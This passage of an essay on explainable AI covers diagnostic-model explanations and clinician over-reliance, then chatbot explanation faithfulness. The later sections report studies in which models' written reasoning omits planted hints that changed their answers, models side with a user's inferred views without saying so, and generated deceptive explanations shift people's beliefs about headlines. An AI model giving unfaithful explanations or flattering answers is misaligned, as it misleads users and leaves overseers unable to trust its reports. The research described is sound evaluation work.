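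Interpretable models do not end the disagreement over reasons either. All the conflicting attributions in this case came from the invented loan formula, which is very simple. If the bank publishes the formula, however, it no longer controls which attributions people see. The applicant or her adviser can calculate her score, compare her with any group whose averages they know, and check the reason in the bank's letter. A formula with dozens of inputs would still be too complicated for most applicants, so the bank would also need to send a short explanation that names the comparison group.

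## A doctor using a diagnostic model: explanations for clinicians and for patients

A bank and an applicant it refuses often have conflicting interests, which gives the bank a reason to choose explanations that suit it. A doctor who uses a diagnostic model is supposed to act in the patient's interest. She also has the training to notice when an explanation makes no medical sense, so explanations of opaque models should help her catch mistakes if they help anyone do so.

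Suppose a model analyses a patient's chest X-ray, estimates an 85 per cent probability of pneumonia and highlights the part of the image that contributed most to that estimate. The doctor sees both before she decides on a treatment.

### What each party wants

A doctor wants to know whether to believe the model's prediction about a particular patient, and she has little time. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a 2026 study of HIV care, clinicians looked for explanations mostly when a prediction conflicted with their own judgment. A cardiovascular clinician interviewed for *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) wanted SHAP explanations to appear by default, with counterfactuals one click away.

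The patient needs a different explanation from the doctor's. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) suggests a plain account of what the result means, how certain it is and whether it changes her options, none of which a heatmap of her lungs would tell her.

Developers want to find faults, and they can use more complex explanations than doctors or patients can. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that seemed to recognise high-risk patients from X-rays at Mount Sinai hospital. It did much worse elsewhere, because it had learned to recognise the X-ray machine that Mount Sinai used for its intensive-care patients. An explanation could have revealed this before the model left the laboratory.

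Regulators want evidence that a device is safe and does what its maker claims. According to *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence* (Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2026), EU rules require a clinical evaluation, adequate accuracy and monitoring after the device goes on sale. But companies can comply in many ways, some more effective than others.

The hospital wants a tool that improves care, that staff will use and that does not lead to lawsuits. These goals can conflict with what the doctor needs. An explanation that only makes her trust the model more will increase its use, but she also needs to know when to ignore it.

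Hospitals also have a reason to tell patients little about AI. In the survey *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (2026), participants trusted clinicians less when the clinicians used AI for predictions. Participants preferred simple risk calculators whose results are easy to explain, but many still wanted to learn how AI works.

A third conflict concerns blame. In *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, Hildt (2025) reports the worry that doctors will follow an opaque model against their own judgment to protect themselves from lawsuits. She thinks it unfair to hold doctors responsible for harm caused by output they cannot understand. But an explanation could make the doctor's position worse. If the heatmap showed that the model had relied on the wrong part of the X-ray, the hospital could say that the doctor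 should have noticed.

### An experiment with deliberately biased models

In a study published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians notice such things. According to The Hospitalist, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

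Participants saw the first two cases without AI, the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Some of the predictions came from a standard model and others from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to also see explanations that highlighted areas of the X-ray, while the other 231 saw only the predictions. Without AI, participants were right 73 per cent of the time.

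| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | About 76% (+2.9 points) | About 77% (+4.4 points) |
| Biased model | About 62% (−11.3 points) | About 64% (−9.1 points) |

The biased models made clinicians much less accurate, and the explanations did not significantly reduce this effect. Most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have. The researchers had made the models' flaws easy to spot in the explanations. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one such model, which relied on low bone density in patients over 80 even though it was irrelevant to the diagnosis. Jabbour was surprised that participants did not notice the flaws.

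The participants were younger than average and took part through a web survey, so clinicians treating real patients might be more careful, but they might also be busier. Either way, a hospital should not assume that a doctor who has seen a heatmap could have caught the model's mistake.

One reason may be that a heatmap shows which regions of an image affected a model's output, but not how. A clinician who sees an unexpected region highlighted can conclude either that the model is wrong or that it has found something new. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes another study, in which some participants saw explanations that contradicted known medical facts and concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

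*Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance (following AI advice when it is wrong) if they make checking the advice easier than accepting it blindly. A heatmap of an X-ray rarely does this, because the doctor still has to read the X-ray herself.

### Newer trials with doctors and laypeople

Later experiments have tested other kinds of explanation, including text. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 laypeople to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. An AI model gave each of them ten correct predictions and two wrong ones. Everyone saw the model's confidence. Depending on their group, they also saw a heatmap, similar images, text written by a language model, or nothing more. The table shows by how many percentage points the AI's help changed their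 accuracy.

| Explanation | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text explanations look best overall only because the AI was right five times out of six. If people responded to each prediction in the same way, text explanations would do worse than no explanation once the AI was right less than about 58 per cent of the time. The overall figures also count false alarms and missed melanomas equally, although missing a melanoma is more serious. Accuracy rose by about 11 points for harmless moles, which implies a rise of only about 1 point for melanomas. The AI therefore prevented many false alarms but barely helped people find cancer.

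A separate language model wrote the texts to support whatever the AI predicted, and they did not describe how the AI had reached its prediction. When the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, the text pointed out that the mole's two halves did not match. This was plausible, and someone without medical training could not easily see that it was misleading.

The researchers also gave 153 primary care doctors a harder task, naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. The doctors' first answer was right 11.5 per cent of the time without AI and about 33 per cent with it. Wrong AI predictions hardly affected their accuracy. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* quotes Xu's interpretation that experts check an explanation against what they know, while less experienced users can treat it as part of the evidence.

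That may be right, since medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did. But doctors who start at 11.5 per cent have few correct answers to lose, so the experiment was a weak test of whether they can resist bad advice. Experience does not always protect doctors who start with higher accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

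In Xu's study, the doctors improved most when they saw only the prediction and its confidence, and least when they also saw text. The difference could be due to chance, although Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports it as a main finding. Text did help doctors' confidence match their accuracy. But text was riskier when doctors saw the AI's answer before forming their own, because the share of doctors who were right only when the AI was right then rose by 19 percentage points. Asking doctors for their own diagnosis first seems a sensible precaution, though the order made no difference to final accuracy.

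Several other studies found that explanations added little or made over-reliance worse:

- In a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5 per cent, which was not a significant improvement. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) counts this among only eight studies, 15.7 per cent of those it covered, with a low risk of bias.
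- Gomez, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI*, studied decisions to refer patients for glaucoma. Post hoc explanations made people follow more of the AI's wrong recommendations, and people working with the AI did worse than the AI alone, which was right 80 per cent of the time.

The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026) found that explanations often raised clinicians' trust in very good systems and lowered it in error-prone ones. But clinicians often could not tell which individual recommendations were wrong.

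Citations might be a better remedy because a doctor can read the source, though doctors may still be misled by the system's answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians a system that answered questions about skin diseases and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians answered alone, judged whether each source supported the system's answer, and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as they corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

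| | At least one citation seemed to support the system's answer | No citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, system right: adopted the right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, system wrong: abandoned the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

Citations that physicians judged supportive were associated with better decisions when the system was right and worse decisions when it was wrong. The citations may not have caused either result. Physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously, and none of them saw the answers without citations.

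There is much less evidence about patients, because the experiments have used laypeople who were not ill. Genc, Ahsen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension*, asked 4,302 online participants to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal, and found that explanations improved their performance. This is encouraging for patients who read their own reports, but they also have to decide what to do about an abnormal report, and they may read an explanation differently when frightened.

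### The argument from the four principles

Amann and colleagues defend explanations with four principles widely used in medical ethics: respect for patients' autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. They conclude that clinical systems without explanations threaten medicine's core values.

Autonomy matters most in informed consent. A patient who agrees to an MRI scan does not need to know every detail, but she should know roughly how it works and what the risks are. Amann and colleagues argue that doctors cannot give patients this kind of information about an opaque system. At a minimum, they want doctors to be able to explain the system's inputs and outputs and how it learned from examples. But these are facts about the system as a whole, which a doctor could get from a leaflet, so the argument supports telling patients about the system more strongly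 than it supports explaining each prediction.

Beneficence and non-maleficence seem to provide a better reason to explain individual predictions. Even a well-tested model makes errors, and a doctor might catch some of them by checking which features mattered. Amann and colleagues note that most diagnostic tests don't offer this much explanation. Doctors know the chemistry behind a blood test but cannot explain one patient's result. Whether such checks prevent harm has to be tested, however, and Jabbour's experiment suggests that doctors may miss even obvious faults. The case for giving explanations to developers is stronger, because they have more time and know what to look for.

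Justice requires models to work well for different groups. Explanations might reveal that a model treats some patients unfairly, but comparing results between groups is more direct, as the study of health costs and medical need showed. Xu and colleagues trained their model to perform about equally well on light and dark skin. When laypeople used it, the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin fell from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

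The four principles therefore support explanations to the extent that explanations work. Amann and colleagues concede that good performance can be enough where an explanation isn't possible.

### Reasons for patients who compete for scarce care

In *"Just" Accuracy?*, Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022) offer an argument about scarce resources, such as livers for transplant, that does not depend on explanations making decisions more accurate. Suppose two patients need the same liver, and an opaque model gives one a 74 per cent chance of surviving five years and the other 71 per cent. The first patient gets the liver.

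Rueda and colleagues argue that justice is about procedure as well as outcomes, so the second patient deserves a reason even if the prediction was right. If only outcomes counted, accuracy would matter most, because it lets the hospital save more lives with the same number of livers. But a fair procedure has to be transparent, avoid bias and let people hold somebody accountable, which is difficult if nobody can say why the model ranked the patients as it did.

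Accuracy may not satisfy the second patient. Suppose poorer patients die sooner after a transplant because they cannot afford the aftercare, and the model accurately ranks them lower. She could object that the health system should pay for her aftercare rather than give the liver to somebody else, but only if she knows that poverty lowered her ranking.

A defender of accuracy could reply that requiring reasons may lead to more deaths. If 800 of 1,000 transplant patients would survive with an opaque model and 790 with an interpretable one, choosing the interpretable model means ten more deaths. Rueda and colleagues answer that accuracy and explainability need not conflict, since some medical models have achieved both. To reconcile the two, they propose judging allocation by "comprehensive outcomes". But when the two do conflict, someone still has to decide how many additional deaths to accept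 for a transparent procedure. Rueda and colleagues do not rule out opaque models altogether, and they give advice to those considering them.

The hospital's choice of reasons also matters. An attribution that compares the second patient with the first would explain the ranking best, but it could reveal the first patient's medical details to the second. The hospital could more safely publish the allocation rule and the inputs it uses, and let an independent reviewer check the second patient's case. This reasoning doesn't easily apply to the pneumonia patient. She isn't competing with anyone for a diagnosis, so she has more reason to care about the model's accuracy.

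### Accuracy first

The philosopher Alex John London thinks accuracy should come first in medicine generally. Rueda and colleagues quote his remark that "decisions that are atheoretic, associationist, and opaque are commonplace in medicine". Doctors prescribe lithium, for example, without fully knowing how it works, because studies show it works. London argues that the same kind of evidence can justify using an AI system, and that demanding explanations may make some systems less accurate. His argument resembles the worry about a double standard for algorithms and people, but he compares AI systems with drugs rather than with human judgment.

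Durán and Jongsma apply Durán and Formanek's argument from reliability to medicine, but think ethical questions remain about acting on an algorithm's results. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) argue that today's common explanation methods may not achieve their aims for individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation.

Validation can also show doctors where a model is less reliable. Suppose tests show that the pneumonia model misses 5 per cent of cases overall but 20 per cent in patients with scarred lungs. For a doctor whose patient has scarred lungs, that fact could be more useful than a heatmap.

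The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, while a model's inputs can change with the X-ray machine, as they did when the Mount Sinai model was tried at other hospitals. Defenders of accuracy could reasonably reply that hospitals should test models on their own patients, since the model's poor performance at those other hospitals exposed the fault. But developers who also use explanations can find some faults sooner and avoid exposing patients to them.

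An accurate model also does not guarantee accurate decisions. The glaucoma study found that people could do worse with a model than the model did alone. Hospitals therefore need to test doctors and models together, along with any explanation the doctors will see. This fits London's view that a system should be judged by evidence that using it improves outcomes. On the present evidence, a hospital that can afford only one safeguard should choose such a test over a heatmap.

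### Four clinical tasks

The right balance also depends on the task. Hildt compares four AI tools.

| Task | What the tool provides | What users need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising cardiac arrest in emergency calls | An alert without an explanation | Whether to act on it within seconds |
| Detecting early Alzheimer's disease in brain scans | A classification and a map of important regions | Whether it makes medical sense, and what to tell the patient |
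| Assessing adults for ADHD | Yes, no or inconclusive, based partly on clinical rules | Who needs to see a senior psychiatrist |
| Advising on ethically difficult treatments | A recommendation and the values behind it | Whether those values match the patient's |

The first tool listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen. In a randomised trial, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who worked without it. They seem to have ignored many of the alerts. Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed, along with poor training and the many false alarms, but nobody has studied the reasons. The danger here was that dispatchers would rely on the tool too little, so an explanation that raised their trust might have saved lives. It would have to be very short, such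 as a display of the caller's words "he isn't breathing", which the dispatcher could check with one question.

Researchers trained three neural networks to diagnose Alzheimer's disease, and each was right more than 82 per cent of the time. LIME highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. Doctors would expect the same disease to affect much the same regions, so they could hardly offer the highlighted regions to a patient as the medical reasons for such a serious diagnosis. They would have to find those reasons in the scan and in other tests.

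The ADHD tool combines a learned model with rules based on British clinical guidance and interviews with one experienced clinician. It gives a definite answer only when the model and the rules agree, and otherwise refers the patient to a senior psychiatrist. Its accuracy was about 94 per cent in one test and 95 per cent in another. Junior staff can check the rules and explain them to patients. But allowing the tool to give an inconclusive answer may protect patients more than the explanation does, because staff then know when not to rely on it.

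The last tool is an experimental model of how ethics committees decide whether to start, continue or stop a treatment. It links 21 factors, including the patient's age, her wishes and the likely benefits. In tests, its recommendations matched those of ethicists in 75 per cent of cases. London's argument does not work well here, because no later test result can show which recommendation was right. Accuracy means only agreement with the ethicists, and a patient who cares more about the quality of her life than its length may reasonably disagree with all of them. She needs to see how the model weighted quality of life against length of life before she can decide whether its advice is useful to her.

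## A chatbot that explains its own answer

In the skin cancer experiment by Xu and colleagues, one model classified the mole and a separate language model wrote a text supporting the result, whereas a chatbot produces both the answer and the explanation. Suppose the refused loan applicant asks a chatbot, "I think the bank has to explain my score. Is that right?" The chatbot says yes and explains that EU consumer credit law requires it. Both the answer and the legal reason are correct, but the chatbot might have said yes only because she suggested it, and its text could look the same.

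Attributions and counterfactuals make it easier to tell these possibilities apart because they come from experiments on a model. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies attribution to language models with a method that builds on LIME. The method changes words in a prompt, measures how much the output shifts, and estimates each word's share of the influence. Since it needs no access to the language model's internals, outsiders can use it on commercial chatbots. It might show that the words "I think" had a large effect on the answer the applicant received. A simpler counterfactual test would be to ask the question again without her opinion.

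A chatbot generates an explanation of its answer the way it generates any other text, word by word. Nothing in that process checks the explanation against what produced the answer. Methods that test how a model behaves when its input changes can mislead too, but their results at least depend on that behavior.

### Reasoning, summaries and justifications

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this reasoning can affect the answer, but it doesn't have to. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the reasoning to the answer, and points out that a model can also go straight from the prompt to the answer. A chatbot could write two paragraphs about credit law even though the applicant's "I think" determined its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026)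 cites evidence that models sometimes continue to write reasoning long after their answer is fixed. It also cites work suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to do the task, which is a reason to trust the steps of a long calculation more than the reasoning behind a yes-or-no answer.

Users of commercial chatbots often see only a summary of the model's reasoning. Even if the reasoning is faithful, the summary may leave out a part that affected the answer.

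If the applicant asks "why?" after getting the answer, the chatbot writes a justification, which cannot have influenced the answer because it was written afterward. The justification may still be accurate, just as people can sometimes correctly say why they did something.

Checking that an explanation fits the answer does not help much, because a justification invented afterwards could easily pass. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) tested six leading closed models, available only through a company's service, on spatial questions about images. Two judges that saw only the models' visible reasoning found that it always agreed with the answer.

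### Testing explanations with planted hints

Researchers usually test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. Then they ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a statement that a Stanford professor believes that option is correct. If the model switches to that option, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether its reasoning mentions that influence.

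In a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, Chen and colleagues gave models six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*. Unfaithful reasoning was longer than faithful reasoning, so users should not take length as a sign of honesty. Rewarding models for correct answers improved faithfulness only modestly, and the gains soon levelled off.

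Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent and had little to do with model size. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice its rate in the Anthropic study. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed since that study, and that he counted acknowledgments differently.

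The last of these matters a great deal. Young counted in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged only the cases where the program found none.

| What the hint said | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
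|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from a stolen answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning passes the word search even if it mentions the professor only once and then gives other reasons for the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the professor's opinion decided the answer.

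In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young concludes that the models suppress what they have recognised. That goes further than the evidence, because the prompt asked only for one of four options, and a short reply has little room to explain what influenced it. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually see no mention of the hint.

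### Results for the newest models

A chatbot could pass a hint test by mentioning every suggestion it receives. To rule this out, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, also counted cases in which a model credited a suggestion that had made no difference. They asked each model to end its answer with a line naming any information it had relied on. They then removed the user's suggestion and collected four more answers. When a model had first given the suggested answer, the suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer again at most once, and as having no influence if it did so at least three times.

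When a suggestion influenced their answer, nine of the eleven leading models mentioned it in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases, even though they had been prompted to. The other two mentioned suggestions more often, but also did so when the suggestions had made no difference.

| | Named a suggestion that changed the answer | Named a suggestion that made no difference | Average accuracy over both kinds of case |
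|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 66% |
| A model that always names the suggestion | 100% | 100% | 50% |

None of the eleven models had an average accuracy above 66 per cent, and random guessing would give 50 per cent.

Training can improve this. Zhou and colleagues took four open models' own responses, corrected only the final line to match the results of the removal test, and trained the models on them. One model's accuracy rose from 49 to 86 per cent. Training a model to acknowledge suggestions in its reasoning worked much less well, and its final answers stayed at chance. Models trained on the corrected responses still got about one response in six wrong, and one trained only on users' suggestions became worse at crediting other sources, such as retrieved documents. The correct labels had to come from counterfactual tests, so the models learned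 to explain themselves from experiments on their behaviour.

In these tests, the applicant knows what she suggested, but she may not know what else a chatbot has read about her. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models by giving them information about a user's preferences, such as whether she was liberal or conservative, and asking for a view on matters such as a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The information was either in her message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of her email. It either stated her preference directly or left the model to infer it from details such as her browsing history.

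Across these conditions, 43 to 58 per cent of the answers took the side the user favoured. In those answers, every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to suit her if the information came from a tool rather than her message, or if the model had to infer her preference. Instructing the models to say how each source shaped the answer narrowed the gap between messages and tools in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the reasoning recorded such decisions less often when the user's message stated the preference.

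A user who asks a chatbot about refugees and receives a well-argued case for her own position will probably think that the chatbot based its answer on those arguments. If the answer was instead based on her browsing history, it is flattery that looks like independent support, and she has no reason to suspect this.

### The objection that explanations are only incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests wrongly classify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A language model's computation involves a vast number of operations, so any readable account must leave some out. An explanation that omits the hint may still correctly report other factors that influenced the answer.

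They tested this on three small models whose reasoning failed the hint test at least 80 per cent of the time. When they replaced the failed reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and the highest rate was 60 per cent. Where the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to it even though it did not mention the hint.

They also had the models write many explanations for the same question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations would mention it rose to nearly 90 per cent for one model but stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. If each explanation independently has a 13.4 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 will is 1 − 0.866¹⁶, or about 90 per cent. But a user who reads only one explanation would still miss the hint more than six times out of seven. For hints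 hidden in metadata or formatting, writing more explanations hardly helped.

The objection is a good reason not to dismiss all written reasoning as fiction. It is a weaker defence of the explanations users receive, because some omissions matter much more than others. The applicant does not need to know every operation behind the chatbot's answer. But she asked for a second opinion, so one of the most important things she could learn is whether the chatbot merely repeated her own.

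### How generated explanations change beliefs

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly AI-generated explanations persuade people. In the study, 589 people in the US each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system called the headline true or false, and participants could revise their rating. About half of them also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Some of the feedback was deceptive. For example, the system called an invented story about an "Abort-a-Palooza" true and supported it with details of a nationwide bus tour.

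| | Effect of a wrong label alone | Further effect of a deceptive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 points | +0.32 points |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 points | −0.72 points |

Explanations therefore made wrong labels considerably more harmful. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected. Explanations that did not logically support the label were less convincing.

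Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may be responsible, as they are when false news spreads. A simpler possibility is that the rating scale leaves less room for honest explanations to change ratings. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point after an honest explanation, but can move down three after a deceptive one. The comparison with bare labels is better evidence that explanations themselves have an effect.

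The researchers selected the explanations for quality, and GPT-3 is now very old, so the effects may differ in size for current chatbots. An earlier version of the study, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), had 1,192 participants because it also covered trivia. One explanation listed as deceptive in its table of examples is that an aeroplane's black box is bright orange, which is true.

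It is harder to say who is right when a chatbot explains a person's values to her than when it explains a headline, which is true or false whatever the chatbot writes. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a friendly chatbot called Day for about a month. An AI system then used the conversations to predict each person's answers to a 57-item questionnaire about values, and gave reasons for every prediction. On the six-point scale, 63.6 per cent of the predictions were within one point of the person's own answer. Random guesses would be that close at most half the time.

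By the end, 13 of the 20 believed that AI can understand human values. Some explanations were convincing for good reasons. The system inferred from one participant's gaming, reading and plans for law school that he was moderately concerned about national stability, which matched what he had reported, although he had never discussed the subject. Other explanations were absurd, such as when the system took a cheap kebab as evidence that someone cared little about wealth.

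One participant had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6. The system gave it a 2 because the subject had never come up. He read this and said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, but the system had shown only that he hadn't mentioned the subject to a chatbot. Yun and colleagues treat his reaction as automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. They recommend that explanations include contrary reasons, uncertainty and the messages behind each inference, so that people can dispute them.

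The study had no group that saw the predictions without the explanations, so it cannot show how much the explanations contributed to the 13 participants' view. In a blind comparison, three-quarters of the participants still thought their own questionnaire answers represented them better than the system's did.

### What companies show and what others want to see

Users want reasons that they can check. The applicant can look up the credit law that the chatbot cited to see whether the answer is right, but this won't show her whether the law influenced the answer. To check that, she would have to open a new conversation and ask the question neutrally, preferably several times, because answers vary. This removal test takes her little effort, but it doesn't work if the chatbot remembers her earlier messages or searches her email.

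Companies have reasons to reveal less of a model's reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by the model instead of the raw reasoning. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the raw text. Anthropic showed users the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, but introduced summaries for longer reasoning with Claude 4 three months later. The commercial worry is real because developers can use one model's reasoning to train another, as DeepSeek did with its own R1 to produce smaller models.

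Hidden reasoning is now common even when nobody asks for it. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* reports that when researchers requested a direct answer, the six closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, still generated hidden reasoning 52 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the questions. The researchers could turn it off or reduce it in some models, but Gemini 4 Argon rejected the setting.

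Showing only a summary of a model's reasoning makes outside evaluation harder. The studies by Young and by Gema and colleagues could compare reasoning with answers because they used open-weight models. An evaluator cannot tell from a summary alone whether the model's reasoning or the summary left out an influence on the answer. Evaluators therefore want the raw text, which a company could share with them confidentially.

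Companies could also run the removal test themselves and report the result to users, which would be more useful than a longer summary. They could report, for instance, that the chatbot gave the same answer in all four attempts without the applicant's opinion. The result would reveal nothing about the model's reasoning that competitors could copy. Running the test would multiply the cost of an answer, so companies might reserve it for legal, medical and financial questions. They might also be reluctant to tell customers how often the chatbot simply agrees with them.

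### Whether a correct answer makes up for an unfaithful explanation

The applicant received the right answer and the right legal reason for it. One could argue that nobody wronged her, even if her own suggestion produced the answer. Robbins's argument about verifiable outputs supports this view, since the applicant can confirm the answer by reading the law. A lawyer might also remember the right answer first and find the relevant article afterwards, and no client would object.

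This defence works if the chatbot offers the law only as a reason to believe the answer. It fails if the chatbot also claims to explain how it reached the answer, for example by saying that it considered the law independently of her view. That claim would be false and could affect what she does next.

Suppose she was 60 per cent sure that the bank had to explain her score. If the chatbot judges such questions independently and is right nine times out of ten, its agreement should raise her confidence to

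(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 93 per cent.

If the chatbot agrees with whatever she suggests, she should remain 60 per cent confident. An explanation that hides her influence on the answer gives her 33 percentage points of unjustified confidence. She might then skip the legal advice centre and write to the bank. That does no harm this time, but she has also learned to treat the chatbot as an independent adviser, and she may rely on it when her next suggestion is wrong.

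The company is responsible, since a chatbot cannot owe anybody an honest account. If a company knows from tests like these that its model's explanations rarely mention a user's influence, and still presents them as the model's reasoning, it treats the user unfairly even when the answer is correct. It withholds information she needs to decide how far to trust the answer. The wrong is trivial if she asked about a recipe, but serious if she is deciding whether to stop a treatment or sue her employer. The company could remove much of the unfairness with a clear label saying that the text gives reasons for the answer and may not describe how the model reached it, provided that people read the label.

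The problem is clearer when the explanation is about someone other than the user. Suppose a loan officer asks a chatbot to assess an application, and it recommends a refusal that is correct under the bank's rules. Its explanation cites the applicant's debt, but a remark in the officer's notes decided the result. If the officer copies this explanation into the refusal letter, the applicant may spend two years paying off debt without learning about the remark, which she could have disputed. Where the GDPR's right to an explanation applies, the letter would also fail to meet the Court of Justice's requirement to explain the procedure and principles actually applied.

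## How scholars classify the ethical challenges, tested on the cases

If a loan refusal letter repeats a chatbot's false reason, the applicant will try to fix the wrong thing, the bank may be breaking the law, and the loan officer may not know that anything is wrong. Scholars have proposed classifications to separate such problems. Some sort them by who needs the explanation or what it is for, and others by what can go wrong or which choices designers face. A good classification should separate problems that need different remedies, even when they look alike.

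### Who needs the explanation

In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) distinguish five classes of stakeholder: users, developers, affected parties, deployers and regulators. They call the things these stakeholders want from an AI system "desiderata". They collected 29 desiderata from more than 100 publications, including fairness, privacy and trust, and matched each with the stakeholders most likely to want it.

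They also propose a model of how explanations are supposed to give people what they want. An explanation method provides information, the information helps someone understand the system, and this understanding affects whether the person's desiderata are satisfied. Context influences the last two steps. For example, a doctor might understand a heatmap with ten minutes to study it but misread it with only ten seconds.

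The model helps to locate failures. When a phone company refused CK a contract, she received information about a good score, which did not explain the refusal. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment received heatmaps that showed the models' flaws but did not recognise the flaws. A teacher who understood exactly why she lost her job but had nobody to appeal to would still not get what she wanted. CK needed different information, the clinicians needed a better way to use theirs, and the teacher would need an appeal process.

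Langer and colleagues also distinguish two ways of satisfying a desideratum. A desire for fairness is satisfied in substance if the system is fair, and "epistemically" if the stakeholder can judge whether it is. A rejection letter that lists an all-female college among the reasons helps the applicant judge the system's fairness but does not make the system fair. The charts in the bar exam experiment did neither, although people who saw them rated the model as more racially fair.

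The list of desiderata is weaker than the model. Most of the publications claimed that XAI would satisfy a desideratum without testing the claim. The list also has no entry for challenging a decision or qualifying next time, which most of the rejected people in the seven cases want.

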